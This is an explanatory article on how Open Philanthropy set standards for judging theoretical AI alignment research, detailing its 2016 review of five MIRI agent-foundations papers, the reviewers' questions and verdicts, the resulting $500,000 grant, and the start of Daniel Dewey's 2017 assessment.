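# Who set Open Philanthropy's standards for judging theoretical alignment proposals

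## Open Philanthropy, its grants and the people who judged them

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco. Most of its money comes from one couple, and it funds causes such as global health, farm animal welfare, biosecurity and reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It has been one of the largest funders of AI safety research, including work on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their operators intend. Some alignment researchers produce mainly definitions, theorems and arguments rather than systems that can be tested. Before funding such work, someone at Open Philanthropy had to judge its quality or find someone else whose judgment they could rely on.

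The couple are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to a history on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers), Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell began a partnership called GiveWell Labs in late 2011. It was renamed the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), and dropped "Project" from its name around December 2019.

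When Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its present name, it said it had helped the couple give more than $4 billion. Other donors had given over $100 million in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 up to the announcement. These newer donors were the main reason for the change. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director explained that many outsiders thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same thing, and that people also confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations. The word "Open" no longer suited the organisation either. In 2014 it had referred partly to unusual transparency, as staff then published notes from nearly every conversation they had with an expert. They stopped doing this as the organisation grew, and the surviving explanations for its grants are much fuller for some years than for others.

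### From first conversation to published page

A mathematician who wants two years of salary to develop a theory of safe AI would deal mainly with a program officer, the staff member who investigates possible grants in an area and recommends them. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the officer holds a first conversation and, if interested, writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Helen Toner, who then managed the process, listed what the officer should find out at this point: what is special about the grant, what different amounts of money would achieve, who else might pay, and what could go wrong.

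If the senior colleague agrees that the idea deserves more time, the officer investigates it in depth, which usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The officer then sends a longer write-up to their manager and senior leadership, who often decide within a week or two. Legally, the decision is only a recommendation, which Coefficient Giving passes to a funder such as the Good Ventures Foundation, and the funder runs its own legal checks. But more than 99.5% of the grants that leadership approved have received money, and most of the others were cancelled or postponed at the grantee's request. Any real judgment of the mathematician's theory is therefore made earlier, by the officer and a few senior people.

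This sequence has no separate stage for advice, and the officer decides whom to ask. On AI, Open Philanthropy came to rely on technical advisors, researchers outside the permanent staff whom it consulted repeatedly. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who led Open Philanthropy at the time, wrote in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016) that the organisation put "strong weight" on their views. Open Philanthropy also commissions academics as external reviewers to assess particular papers, but they have no continuing role. It used both advisors and external reviewers in its 2016 review of five papers and results from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that then worked mainly on the theory of safe AI. The advisors' assessments in that review are called internal reviews, although the advisors were not staff.

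The last step, when it happens, is a public page, which Open Philanthropy writes itself. In the early years, the officer's write-up served both for the internal decision and for publication. Karnofsky reported that by September 2016 other staff were producing the public version, and the organisation had stopped writing in detail about every grant. Most of the grants without a detailed page would get a database entry with the date, amount and recipient. His reason was the time that public writing took. Two blog posts on why AI risk deserved funding had taken him more than 70 hours and still only outlined the thinking. A bare entry for a later grant is therefore weak evidence of how carefully the grant was judged, since the officer's internal write-up stays private.

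### What "hits-based" giving permits

Open Philanthropy does not expect most of its bets to look sensible to outsiders. It was willing to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail, and Karnofsky (2016) explained why in *Hits-based giving*. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, so a funder who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between them. Karnofsky suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good philanthropy does, just as they account for much of the profit in venture capital, and concluded that a funder should accept many failures to find them.

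In the essay, Open Philanthropy rejected familiar safeguards such as requiring strong evidence before funding something or deferring to expert opinion. Karnofsky did think it a bad sign if no experts agreed with a grant, but where experts disagreed, he thought staff should learn enough to side with some of them. He also wanted as few people as possible making each decision, because he thought compromises among many people tend to be defensible and unexceptional. At the time, he and Tuna signed off on every grant, but in the long term they wanted the best-informed staff member to largely determine the grants in a field.

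Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, contrasted this with government funders such as the US National Institutes of Health, where several reviewers score each application against fixed criteria and the funder aggregates the scores. He argued that applicants learn to write for the criteria and that averaging leaves little room for an unusual judgment. He preferred to find people who would decide as he and Tuna would if they had more time and expertise, and to trust them. He conceded that it is very hard to tell whom to trust, and that a trusted person may favour friends over merit.

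Karnofsky used a working rule, which he called 50/40/10, for how far senior staff should trust a program officer's judgment. If an officer recommends ten grants of equal size, senior staff should be convinced by at least five. They may be unconvinced by up to four more, as long as they can imagine being convinced if they knew more. The officer can make the tenth even if senior staff see no case for it, provided the possible harm is manageable. It is less clear how much AI grants relied on this latitude. Dewey (2017), in a talk as the program officer for AI risk, mentioned that senior staff were spending a lot of their time on the area, which suggests they questioned its grants more closely than the rule requires.

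The current version of the policy, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps most of this. The organisation still does not require consensus, and experienced staff can approve some grants on their own authority; one grant went from proposal to approval in three days. But the policy now includes an explicit condition that staff will not fund a project if they are unsure what success would look like. That condition is easy to meet for a vaccine trial but could be very hard to meet for a theory about machines that do not exist yet.

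### Two kinds of theory, and why they are hard to judge

A theoretical alignment proposal is a plan to make AI systems safe mainly through mathematics, formal models or conceptual argument rather than experiments on existing systems. The purest example is agent foundations, MIRI's main research programme at the time of the 2016 review. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and the programme seeks the basic theory of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. The part that seeks complete, principled descriptions of reasoning and decision-making is called highly reliable agent design (HRAD). The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the aim as knowing how to design agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never foresaw.

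One of their problems is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements whose truth is fixed by logic but would take too much computation to work out. For example, the digit of π in decimal position 10 to the power of 100 is fixed, but nobody can calculate it, so a sensible reasoner would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assigns probability 1 to whatever follows from the axioms a reasoner accepts and 0 to whatever contradicts them, so the reasoner would have to know the digit already. Logical induction, a 2016 MIRI result, is a way to assign such statements probabilities that improve as the computation runs longer.

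Arbital's *Approval directed agents* presents a different approach, Paul Christiano's idea of training from human approval. Christiano was an alignment researcher and one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors. In his proposal, a machine, Arthur, works for a human, Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Arthur needs no grand objective of its own, and an action that Hugh would recognise as a dirty trick gets a low rating. The weakness is that Hugh can only mark down what he understands. Dewey later used "learning to reason from humans" for a broader version, drawn largely from Christiano, in which people demonstrate and approve individual steps of reasoning.

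The two examples differ in how soon anyone can try them. By the time of Dewey's 2017 talk, OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had jointly published an experiment in which a system showed a person a series of behaviours and learned from the person's ratings. Dewey called the direction very promising and linked it to Christiano's ideas. Agent foundations offered no comparable demonstration. A referee can check every line of a proof about logical uncertainty without knowing whether it will make a future machine safer, because that depends on how people build the machine. Dewey acknowledged a similar problem for the whole field, since nobody can rerun the long-term future to see which grants helped. He proposed tracking the growth of the research field instead, which could at least be measured.

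On its page about the 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that few people clearly had the right context to evaluate MIRI's technical research, which often fell outside any academic subfield. People who do have that context have usually worked on the problem or a competing approach, and know the authors. A professor with no such ties can say whether a theorem is difficult but may never have thought about the risk it is meant to reduce. In its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy therefore asked both whether solving MIRI's research problems would reduce AI risk and how much progress the work had made on them.

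Open Philanthropy knew about the ties and accepted them. In his essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky accepted that program officers would often be friends with their best advisors and grantees, and relied on disclosure to decision-makers and a deliberate search for opposing views. The organisation has not written publicly about such relationships since August 2017. Its internal rules are now firmer, at least on paper. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, investigators must list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors who overlap with their grants, and the legal team can recommend an independent reviewer or have the investigator withdraw.

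Karnofsky said publicly what he wanted from this kind of work well before he had much money to direct to it. In May 2012, when he was co-executive director of GiveWell, he explained in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then known. He objected that its plan meant betting the world on a complex theory without testing it first. He asked for clear replies to his arguments, more impressive endorsements, and harmless innovations whose worth outsiders could recognise, preferably by buying them. The last two requests rely on outside opinion, which is slightly at odds with the essay he wrote four years later in praise of funding against the consensus.

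### Four ways to set a standard

A person can set the standard for judging a theory by choosing what to ask about it. Toner's list for early conversations covers money, timing, strategy and risk, and the officer decides what to ask about the mathematics. If Open Philanthropy asks a professor only how much progress a paper represents, it will not learn whether the professor thinks the whole subject is a dead end.

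Technical advisors and external reviewers hold a different power, that of answering the questions, which is what most people mean by expert review. Their answers aren't binding, so much depends on who decides how much weight to give them. In the hits-based essay, Karnofsky expected officers to seek plenty of advice and decide for themselves what to make of it. The funding decision can differ widely from the reviewers' assessment, as when Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after the 2016 review despite strong reservations about the research.

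A request for proposals is a public call that states which research a funder wants and invites applications. The people who write it influence which proposals come in, before any review begins. Open Philanthropy staff consulted technical advisors on the list of 21 research areas in the 2025 *Request for Proposals*, and admitted that the list leaned towards areas their own evaluators knew. Researchers could propose work outside the list, but applications within it had priority.

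The same person may do more than one of these jobs. In 2016 Dewey wrote one of the two assessments of logical induction and was also one of the three staff members whose opinions determined what MIRI would get.

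## The 2016 review of five MIRI papers

By 2016, Open Philanthropy staff had been talking with MIRI for years, and those conversations had helped persuade them to make AI risk a focus area. They still found it hard to tell how good MIRI's research was. They were considering a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Before deciding, they had technical advisors, commissioned academics and members of their own staff review five of MIRI's recent results.

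### How Open Philanthropy chose the papers and reviewers

MIRI supplied the candidate papers, all from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy asked it to lean towards papers by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would be likely to contribute. It was also wary of older papers that MIRI might have written with Christiano, since he would be one of the reviewers.

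In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built software that can reason about proofs like its own. The other four results concerned logical uncertainty. Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues wrote *Inductive Coherence* (2016), about giving mathematical statements probabilities that respect the logical relations between them. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor studied how to predict the results of computations that are too demanding to run in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016). Kosoy's *Optimal Predictors* was an unfinished draft. MIRI presented the last result, logical induction, in person because nobody had written it up yet.

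Each of the four written papers went to two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors. The advisors were Christiano (then at the University of California, Berkeley), Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford), Christopher Olah (Google Brain) and Dario Amodei (OpenAI). MIRI (2016) pointed out when it announced the grant that all four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on a different line of research that Open Philanthropy also wanted to fund.

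The external reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Three of the written papers had two external reviews each. The HOL paper had only one, because Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone with the right background. The total was therefore seven reviews from eight reviewers, a small discrepancy that Open Philanthropy did not explain. Logical induction, which MIRI thought was its most impressive result, had no external review because MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Dewey and Christiano heard the presentation and wrote the only two assessments of it.

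Open Philanthropy published nine of the 17 written assessments in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). It withheld the reviews of the two unpublished results, and only three of the four advisors agreed to let it publish their reviews.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and in particular whether it would help make advanced AI safer. When the reviews were in, he, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead met the technical advisors for a day to compare impressions, without the commissioned academics. Beckstead, normally a program officer for scientific research, was the main investigator. On Open Philanthropy's page about the grant, "we" refers mainly to Dewey, Karnofsky and Beckstead.

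### Two sets of questions

Before sending the papers out, Beckstead explained in an email what he would ask each group of reviewers. He sent it to Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director and an author of two of the papers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016) includes the email as an appendix.

Beckstead wanted the outsiders to assess questions he thought qualified computer scientists could answer: whether the argument was reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and how significant they were. By significance he meant better understanding of "reasoning under deductive limitations", which is reasoning by someone who lacks the time to work out everything that follows from what they know. He explicitly excluded reducing AI risk from this definition and left that question to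 the advisors, who would also judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, whether or not they thought the agenda worthwhile.

The forms that the reviewers filled in follow the same division:

| Subject | External reviewers | Technical advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the argument | Is the reasoning defensible, and does the paper build on the right earlier work? | Optional comments |
| Novelty | Who else studies this, and what would the conclusions add? | Optional comments |
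| Difficulty | How long would someone else need to derive similar results? | Optional comments |
| Significance | Do the results shed light on good reasoning under deductive limitations, and could they lead to more? | Is the obstacle to safe AI that MIRI has in mind a real one, and how much does the paper do about it? |
| Alternatives | Not asked | Are other approaches or people better placed to overcome the obstacle? |
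| AI safety | Not asked | How might the work turn out relevant or irrelevant, and how promising is it beside other approaches? |
| Clarity | Can others understand the paper and build on it? | Not asked |

Open Philanthropy used the commissioned academics' reviews to help judge how much progress MIRI had made. Nobody asked the academics whether MIRI's work would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy relied on its advisors and staff to judge whether the research was relevant, so an enthusiastic review could not have helped MIRI much on that question. Nobody outside Open Philanthropy's regular circle checked the advisors' answers.

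The outsiders judged the papers by MIRI's own stated aim. According to their form, the authors thought their results shed light on good reasoning under deductive limitations, and the form linked to MIRI's explanation. The advisors had a vaguer standard. They had to compare each paper with other approaches to safe AI, but each advisor chose the comparison. One had in mind the proposals sent to the Future of Life Institute, another funder of AI safety research. Another's model of good work was double Q-learning, a method that corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its situation is. A rating of "Less promising than usual" could therefore mean different things from different advisors. Their opinions were also not fully independent, because one advisor revised a review after talking to other reviewers.

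### Software that approves its own successor

HOL is a logic used in proof assistants, programs that check each step of the mathematical proofs people write in them. Fallenstein and Kumar were interested in a program that replaces itself with a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable. That version will later have to check its own replacement in the same way. This is difficult because, by Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a consistent logical system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot simply establish that whatever its successor proves will be true.

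One way around the problem is to give each version slightly stronger assumptions than its successor. Fallenstein and Kumar did this with assumptions about inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove they exist. If assuming that n of these sets exist is enough to prove a statement inside the system's model of itself, their software automatically proves that the statement is also true outside the model, assuming that n + 1 exist. A program that starts with a larger n can approve a longer chain of successors.

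Open Philanthropy's outside reviewer for this paper was impressed. As far as the reviewer knew, nobody had built such a tower of reasoning to arbitrary depth in a general-purpose logic that a computer can check. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start a similar project immediately, though any of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year. The main criticism was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program. They also seemed not to have built a working proof checker inside HOL, which the application would need. The reviewer still called the results an important milestone and thought follow-on work deserved support.

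Both advisors admitted that they were not well qualified to judge the paper technically. One rated its promise "Fairly typical". This advisor thought that people would probably be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, and that systems reasoning with probabilities would not have the same difficulty trusting themselves. For part of this view, the advisor only cited an essay by Christiano. But the advisor also thought that anyone who considered the matter settled had probably not engaged seriously with MIRI's argument, and that the paper was a meaningful step if the difficulty was real.

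The other advisor thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "Less promising than usual". They expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only when it helped. If someone did build a theorem-proving AI, the advisor thought there would probably be easier ways to let it improve itself, such as adding new assumptions for each generation up to some finite number, or changing only certain components and keeping the rest fixed.

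Soares replied that MIRI had tried the modular approach and found that it didn't help. Adding assumptions up to a finite depth would work in a sense, but he thought the difficulty was a symptom of a deeper gap in the theory of reasoning, which he wanted to understand. He agreed that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because it already offers a precise language for claims such as "this program outputs 7", which makes it the simplest setting for studying a reasoner that cannot compute everything. He didn't think rules of thumb would avoid the problem either, because if they approximate a method that fails when it reasons about itself, they will probably fail too.

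Soares and the advisors agreed that people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason, but Soares believed that aligning such systems without it would be much harder than the advisors expected. He was also more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people build first. He thought these were the real disagreements. If he was right about both, it made sense to work on theory that had no obvious use in existing systems. A reviewer could hardly settle either point by reading the HOL paper.

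### Predicting computations too large to run

The reviewers found more to criticise in *Asymptotic Convergence*. It is about online learning, in which a program makes a series of predictions and learns from the outcomes. Usually the program sees each outcome before making the next prediction. Garrabrant and colleagues considered what happens when the delay before it sees the outcomes grows without limit, as it would if the program were predicting the results of larger and larger computations. For example, it might have to predict whether the 10th digit of π is a 7, then the 100th, then the 1,000th, and so on.

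Lucky guessers can look better than good forecasters. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and asks for one prediction of the result, then asks for ten predictions of a second flip before revealing it, 100 of a third and 1,000 of a fourth. An honest forecaster always gives heads a probability of 50% and, under the usual squared-error scoring, loses a quarter of a point per prediction, or about 278 points after four coins. A gambler who is always certain of heads loses nothing when right and a full point when wrong. If the first three coins come up tails and the fourth comes up heads, the gambler has lost only 111 points. If the fifth coin, with 10,000 predictions, comes up tails, the gambler falls far behind. A program that follows whichever forecaster has the best total score will keep switching to the wrong one, however long it waits.

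The paper's solution, an algorithm called EvOp, compares forecasters only on a series of predictions in which each was made after the previous answer was known. In the example, a gambler then gets one chance per coin and soon falls behind. The main theorem is that EvOp's predictions become as good as the best possible on any subsequence where one of its forecasters already makes the best possible predictions. That is a strong condition, and the paper acknowledges that its bounds on how long EvOp would take are "very, very weak" and that the algorithm is not practical.

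Open Philanthropy's first external reviewer found several problems in the proof of Lemma 7, on which the main result depends, and similar ones in Lemma 8. The proof of Lemma 7 defines certain quantities using the length of the series on which two forecasters are compared. That length depends partly on later events, so the quantities might carry information about outcomes that the forecasters were not supposed to know yet. The proof also applies an inequality that holds for fixed numbers to a random one, and it assumes without proof that a sequence is a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the present one. The reviewer concluded that the results could not be verified from the paper as it stood, but suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort.

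This reviewer estimated that a postdoc or junior professor who knew the area could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, and would need perhaps a month or two to write out a correct proof. The second reviewer thought any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive the main results in "a day or two". This lower estimate is less persuasive, because the reviewer justified it by saying the authors had only shown that their algorithm finishes in finite time. The main theorem is about how well the algorithm predicts, as the same reviewer's summary correctly stated. The two outsiders also disagreed about earlier research. One knew of no other paper on unbounded delays, and the other cited results that already covered some cases. Neither saw much significance in the paper, and the second expected no significant future work to come from it.

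The advisor whose review is public could follow the mathematics but was not impressed either. Experts already knew that a learner with access to a perfect predictor can cope with data in an unusual order, so a version of this result for delayed data seemed unsurprising. The advisor hesitated between "Less promising than usual" and "No special claim to relevance" because the technical contribution was too small. The advisor listed better approaches, including papers by Christiano and Steinhardt, two of the four advisors.

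The same advisor was fairly open to the subject. The advisor found logical uncertainty interesting and thought that AI systems people understand better in theory are probably safer. After talking with other reviewers, the advisor saw a further reason to study it. A designer can give a machine a model of the world so flexible that the truth is almost certainly among the possibilities it considers. The main remaining source of error is then that the machine can't do all the necessary calculation, and a theory of logical uncertainty would help with that. But the advisor preferred to assume that designers will get the model wrong somehow, and to build systems that can tolerate the mistake.

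They also disagreed about whether logical uncertainty would help a machine work out what would happen if it acted differently. The advisor thought it wouldn't, although progress on such hypothetical reasoning might help with logical uncertainty. Soares gave the example of two copies of a program that must each choose whether to cooperate with the other. Each should notice that if it cooperates, its copy will too. But the program is deterministic, so one of the two choices is logically impossible from the start. To consider both, the program needs a way to reason about false mathematical statements that it has not yet disproved.

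### How MIRI answered the criticism of the proof

Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax". He said that Taylor had posted clarifications confirming that the relevant quantities depend only on earlier observations and that the sequence is a Markov chain, and that MIRI had added them to the paper. This answers two of the reviewer's objections. He did not mention the random number in the inequality, although the reviewer had suggested a way to fix that step. The final version of the paper is dated 7 September 2016, a day after MIRI announced the grant, so the staff who decided on the grant had judged an earlier version.

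He had a stronger answer to another complaint. The first reviewer had asked why the paper did not just use exponential weighting, a standard method that gives each forecaster an influence based on its past losses. Soares correctly replied that the coin example was there to show why this fails. After a long run of predictions about a single coin, the gambler who guessed correctly has by far the lowest total loss and gets nearly all the weight, just before the next coin makes that past success worthless. The reviewer had missed the purpose of a central example, which doesn't excuse the gaps in the proof but gives some support to MIRI's claim that specialists were reading the papers as attempts at a more familiar problem.

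He agreed with nearly everything in the second review, including that the algorithm was easy to come up with. He thought neither *Asymptotic Convergence* nor *Inductive Coherence* was very interesting alone. The first shows how to learn from patterns, such as the frequency of 7s in π, and the second shows how to respect logic, for example by not giving two incompatible statements probabilities that add up to more than 1. MIRI was surprised that the simplest methods for doing each did not work together, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

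### Soares's forecasts

Beckstead had asked MIRI to predict the reviews before anyone wrote them, so that Open Philanthropy could better interpret them. Soares gave probabilities that outsiders would consider each paper bad, "meh" or good, but warned that he had not thought very hard about the numbers.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | One outsider, clearly favourable |
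| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two outsiders, neither impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two outsiders, both critical |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews, not published |

With one or two outsiders per paper, nobody can tell whether these percentages were well calibrated. His more specific predictions are easier to check. He expected people to complain that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored obvious simplifications from online learning, and they did. He also expected the advisors to be unsure why MIRI cared so much about logical uncertainty, and the advisor who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* wrote almost exactly that.

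He was wrong about the mathematics. He said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect, apart from typos, or if reviewers found serious technical flaws in any of the papers. Neither outsider claimed that the main theorem was false, but one found important errors in its proof and the other was not convinced that all the arguments were rigorous. He was also too pessimistic about the HOL paper, which he had expected most outsiders not to understand.

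These two misses affect how much we can learn from the reviews. MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long conversations, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, a lukewarm review is weak evidence of poor work, because good work would have received one too. Open Philanthropy repeated the warning on its grant page and admitted that it had found no compelling alternative. But the outside reviewers praised one paper highly and found faults in another paper that its authors had missed. They could evidently tell some good technical work from bad, even if they could not judge its purpose.

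Yudkowsky had raised a deeper objection in an email before the review, and Open Philanthropy saw parts of the email. He thought progress in AI safety mostly meant getting clearer about what the problems are. His example was a machine with an off switch. It is easy to joke that holding the switch might be dangerous, but it takes more thought to see that nobody knows how to design a machine that has no preference about whether someone presses it. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had proposed a solution that completely failed, but Yudkowsky still counted it as considerable progress because anyone who knew it would understand the problem better.

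Yudkowsky expected that a technique usable in a safe AI would have a core simple enough to explain in three paragraphs, and that most reviewers would think they could have come up with it themselves. He thought that if MIRI's solutions looked difficult, MIRI was probably still confused. By this standard, asking how long a graduate student would need to reproduce a proof is almost the wrong question. He had a point, because finding the right problem can be far harder than solving it. But a funder would have trouble using his standard, because MIRI could take a hard proof as evidence of honest struggle and an easy one as evidence of insight. An outsider would need some other way to recognise failure.

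The review depended on more than difficulty. Neither outsider who read *Inductive Coherence* estimated how long it would take to reproduce. The first left the question blank and wrote mostly about whether the paper had defined the right thing. The paper requires a reasoner's probabilities to settle down eventually in certain orderly ways, but the reviewer saw no reason why those ways would matter to anyone who has to decide in limited time. Such a person also couldn't tell how close today's probability is to the final one. The reviewer was quite enthusiastic about the general area but still found MIRI's version of the problem unhelpful. Yudkowsky's distinction does not answer this criticism of the paper's concepts.

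### The verdict and the $500,000

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations, and that the research had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other work it might support. It was much less sure of the second conclusion than of the first. Apart from the HOL paper and the mixed response to *Optimal Predictors*, reviewers of both kinds had found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive.

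The best-known line of the assessment compares everything under review with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy used this comparison to summarise a conversation about MIRI's overall productivity with its technical advisors, not with the professors it had commissioned. The advisors thought the word "unsupervised" was important, because a student with a good supervisor would have achieved substantially more. The overall judgment of MIRI's progress therefore came from the advisors, even though this was the question on which the professors were supposed to help most.

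The advisors generally did not think that solving the problems of agent foundations would be crucial for reducing AI risk. Some thought that solutions could be beneficial but would be hard to reach. They agreed most strongly that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to be useful if people developed transformative AI within 20 years through deep learning. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In deep learning, designers train large networks of simple units on data, without starting from a theory of how the finished system will reason. The advisors' judgment therefore depended partly on a forecast about technology, which none of the five papers could confirm or refute.

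Of the four advisors, Christiano tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI and had been thinking about these topics the longest. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem better than the others and have a clearer idea of how MIRI's work could help. One could as easily suppose that people who spend years on a question come to overestimate its importance. Open Philanthropy treated Christiano's optimism as a reason to doubt the more negative view, but did not adopt his view.

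That doubt was one reason Open Philanthropy gave any money. It considered amounts from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 for one year as the amount that would "most accurately signal" its attitude. Good Ventures made the award in August 2016, according to its grant entry, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The grant was the largest MIRI had ever received, and equal to more than a quarter of its annual spending of just under $2 million. Open Philanthropy expected to give similar amounts to some of its stronger academic grantees, but said it did not consider MIRI's research alone to be worth as much as theirs.

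Several of its other reasons were unrelated to the five papers. MIRI had written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others did, and the advisors and decision-makers broadly agreed that it deserved some support for that. MIRI had also helped to start other useful projects, and it might attract more people to AI safety. It would add to the variety of approaches, since its researchers were unusually pessimistic about standard methods. It had also begun a new programme on machine learning, which the advisors had not examined closely because there was hardly any work to examine. Part of the money was compensation for the time senior staff had spent on the review.

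Open Philanthropy also had reservations beyond the mathematics. It thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had put mainstream AI researchers off the subject, and that nearly all of MIRI's staff lacked practical experience of machine learning. It saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after a year, but after two years it would probably want a clearer case for the relevance of agent foundations, impressive results from the machine learning programme, or some other new benefit.

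### The argument over which papers to review

MIRI welcomed the grant and openly called the reviews "generally negative." It found most of the objections reasonable but remained more confident than the reviewers that the two logical uncertainty papers were steps in the right direction. If the reviewers had not seen this, MIRI reasoned, either it had explained the work badly or no one could tell from the papers alone why the results mattered.

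Gregory Lewis, a reader who had followed MIRI for several years, did not find this convincing. In a public exchange with MIRI staff during its fundraiser that October, he asked why it had submitted such weak papers. Because people had long doubted the technical quality of MIRI's work, he said, he would have sent whatever academics were most likely to admire. He thought it was hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey had spent 100 hours studying MIRI's research and outside experts had reviewed it. He thought the simplest explanation for the result was that the research was not very good. Even so, he considered the comparison with a graduate student harsh, given how Open Philanthropy had selected the papers.

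Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that MIRI had sent a more academic paper, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, and that Open Philanthropy had decided not to review it. The paper is about agents that have to predict one another. MIRI later presented it at a leading AI conference, and Soares had given it at least a 40% chance of a good rating from outsiders, a higher chance than he gave any paper in the review. Soares said only that it did not meet Open Philanthropy's other criteria. One of these may have been independence from Christiano, to avoid a conflict of interest. He was not an author of the paper, but he had helped develop reflective oracles, the mathematical tool it relies on.

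Soares thought the problems began with a misunderstanding. Beckstead had asked for MIRI's most important results, and one of those was that the methods in *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* did not fit together. Open Philanthropy then had the two papers reviewed separately, which made that result easy to miss. Soares had also told Beckstead there was only an 8% chance that outsiders would think *Asymptotic Convergence* was good. He meant that the paper by itself revealed little about MIRI's abilities. He believed Open Philanthropy had taken him to mean that the outsiders' opinions would reveal little, and had then given considerable weight to its advisors' opinions of the same papers.

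His forecasts from before the review partly support this account. He told Beckstead that he counted the two papers as a single result, and that MIRI found *Asymptotic Convergence* exciting mostly in combination with the other paper. But Beckstead's email had also invited MIRI to say if the exercise was a waste of time and to suggest something better, and Soares did neither in the reply he published.

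In the exchange with Lewis, Soares readily conceded that the proofs were easy, and said MIRI had finished the one in *Asymptotic Convergence* in less than a week. He thought the achievement was Garrabrant's insight that a reasoner needed two separate abilities and that the obvious ways to provide them were incompatible. The reviewers had mainly assessed the step from that insight to a formal proof. He admitted that it is much harder to judge afterwards how difficult an insight was, and blamed himself for explaining MIRI's thinking badly. Halfway through the review, Dewey had written up his understanding of the research, and Soares discovered how many of his own explanations had failed.

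The promise of better explanations did not persuade Lewis. He bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable about its research, and later admitted that he had lost. In 2017 Open Philanthropy reported that an outside machine learning researcher had given MIRI's work on logical induction a very positive review.

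## Daniel Dewey's 2017 assessment of agent foundations

When Open Philanthropy explained its 2016 grant to MIRI, it said it hoped to write more about MIRI's research later. Dewey did so in mid-2017 in an EA Forum post, *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. The post is the fullest public statement of what an Open Philanthropy program officer looked for in theoretical alignment research, and it gives rough probabilities for Dewey's main conclusions.

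Dewey presented the assessment as his own view. Other staff, the technical advisors and MIRI had all commented on a draft. In many of the comments, they disagreed with his arguments or probabilities, and some comments contradicted others. This feedback led him to think it "very likely" that parts of the post were wrong, though he didn't know which. He published an imperfect version instead of revising it further so that people outside a small circle of colleagues could correct him. The post is therefore good evidence of how Dewey reasoned, but weaker evidence of what Open Philanthropy as a whole believed.

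### The case for HRAD in Open Philanthropy's words

Dewey gave four examples of HRAD problems. One is logical uncertainty, and another is how a machine should learn about a world that contains the machine itself and perhaps other agents simulating it. A third is decision theory, or how a machine should choose when its decision is logically tied to someone else's, as in Soares's example of the two copies. The fourth is "Vingean reflection", or how to reason reliably about a similar but more powerful agent without simulating it, as Fallenstein and Kumar's self-replacing program would have to do.

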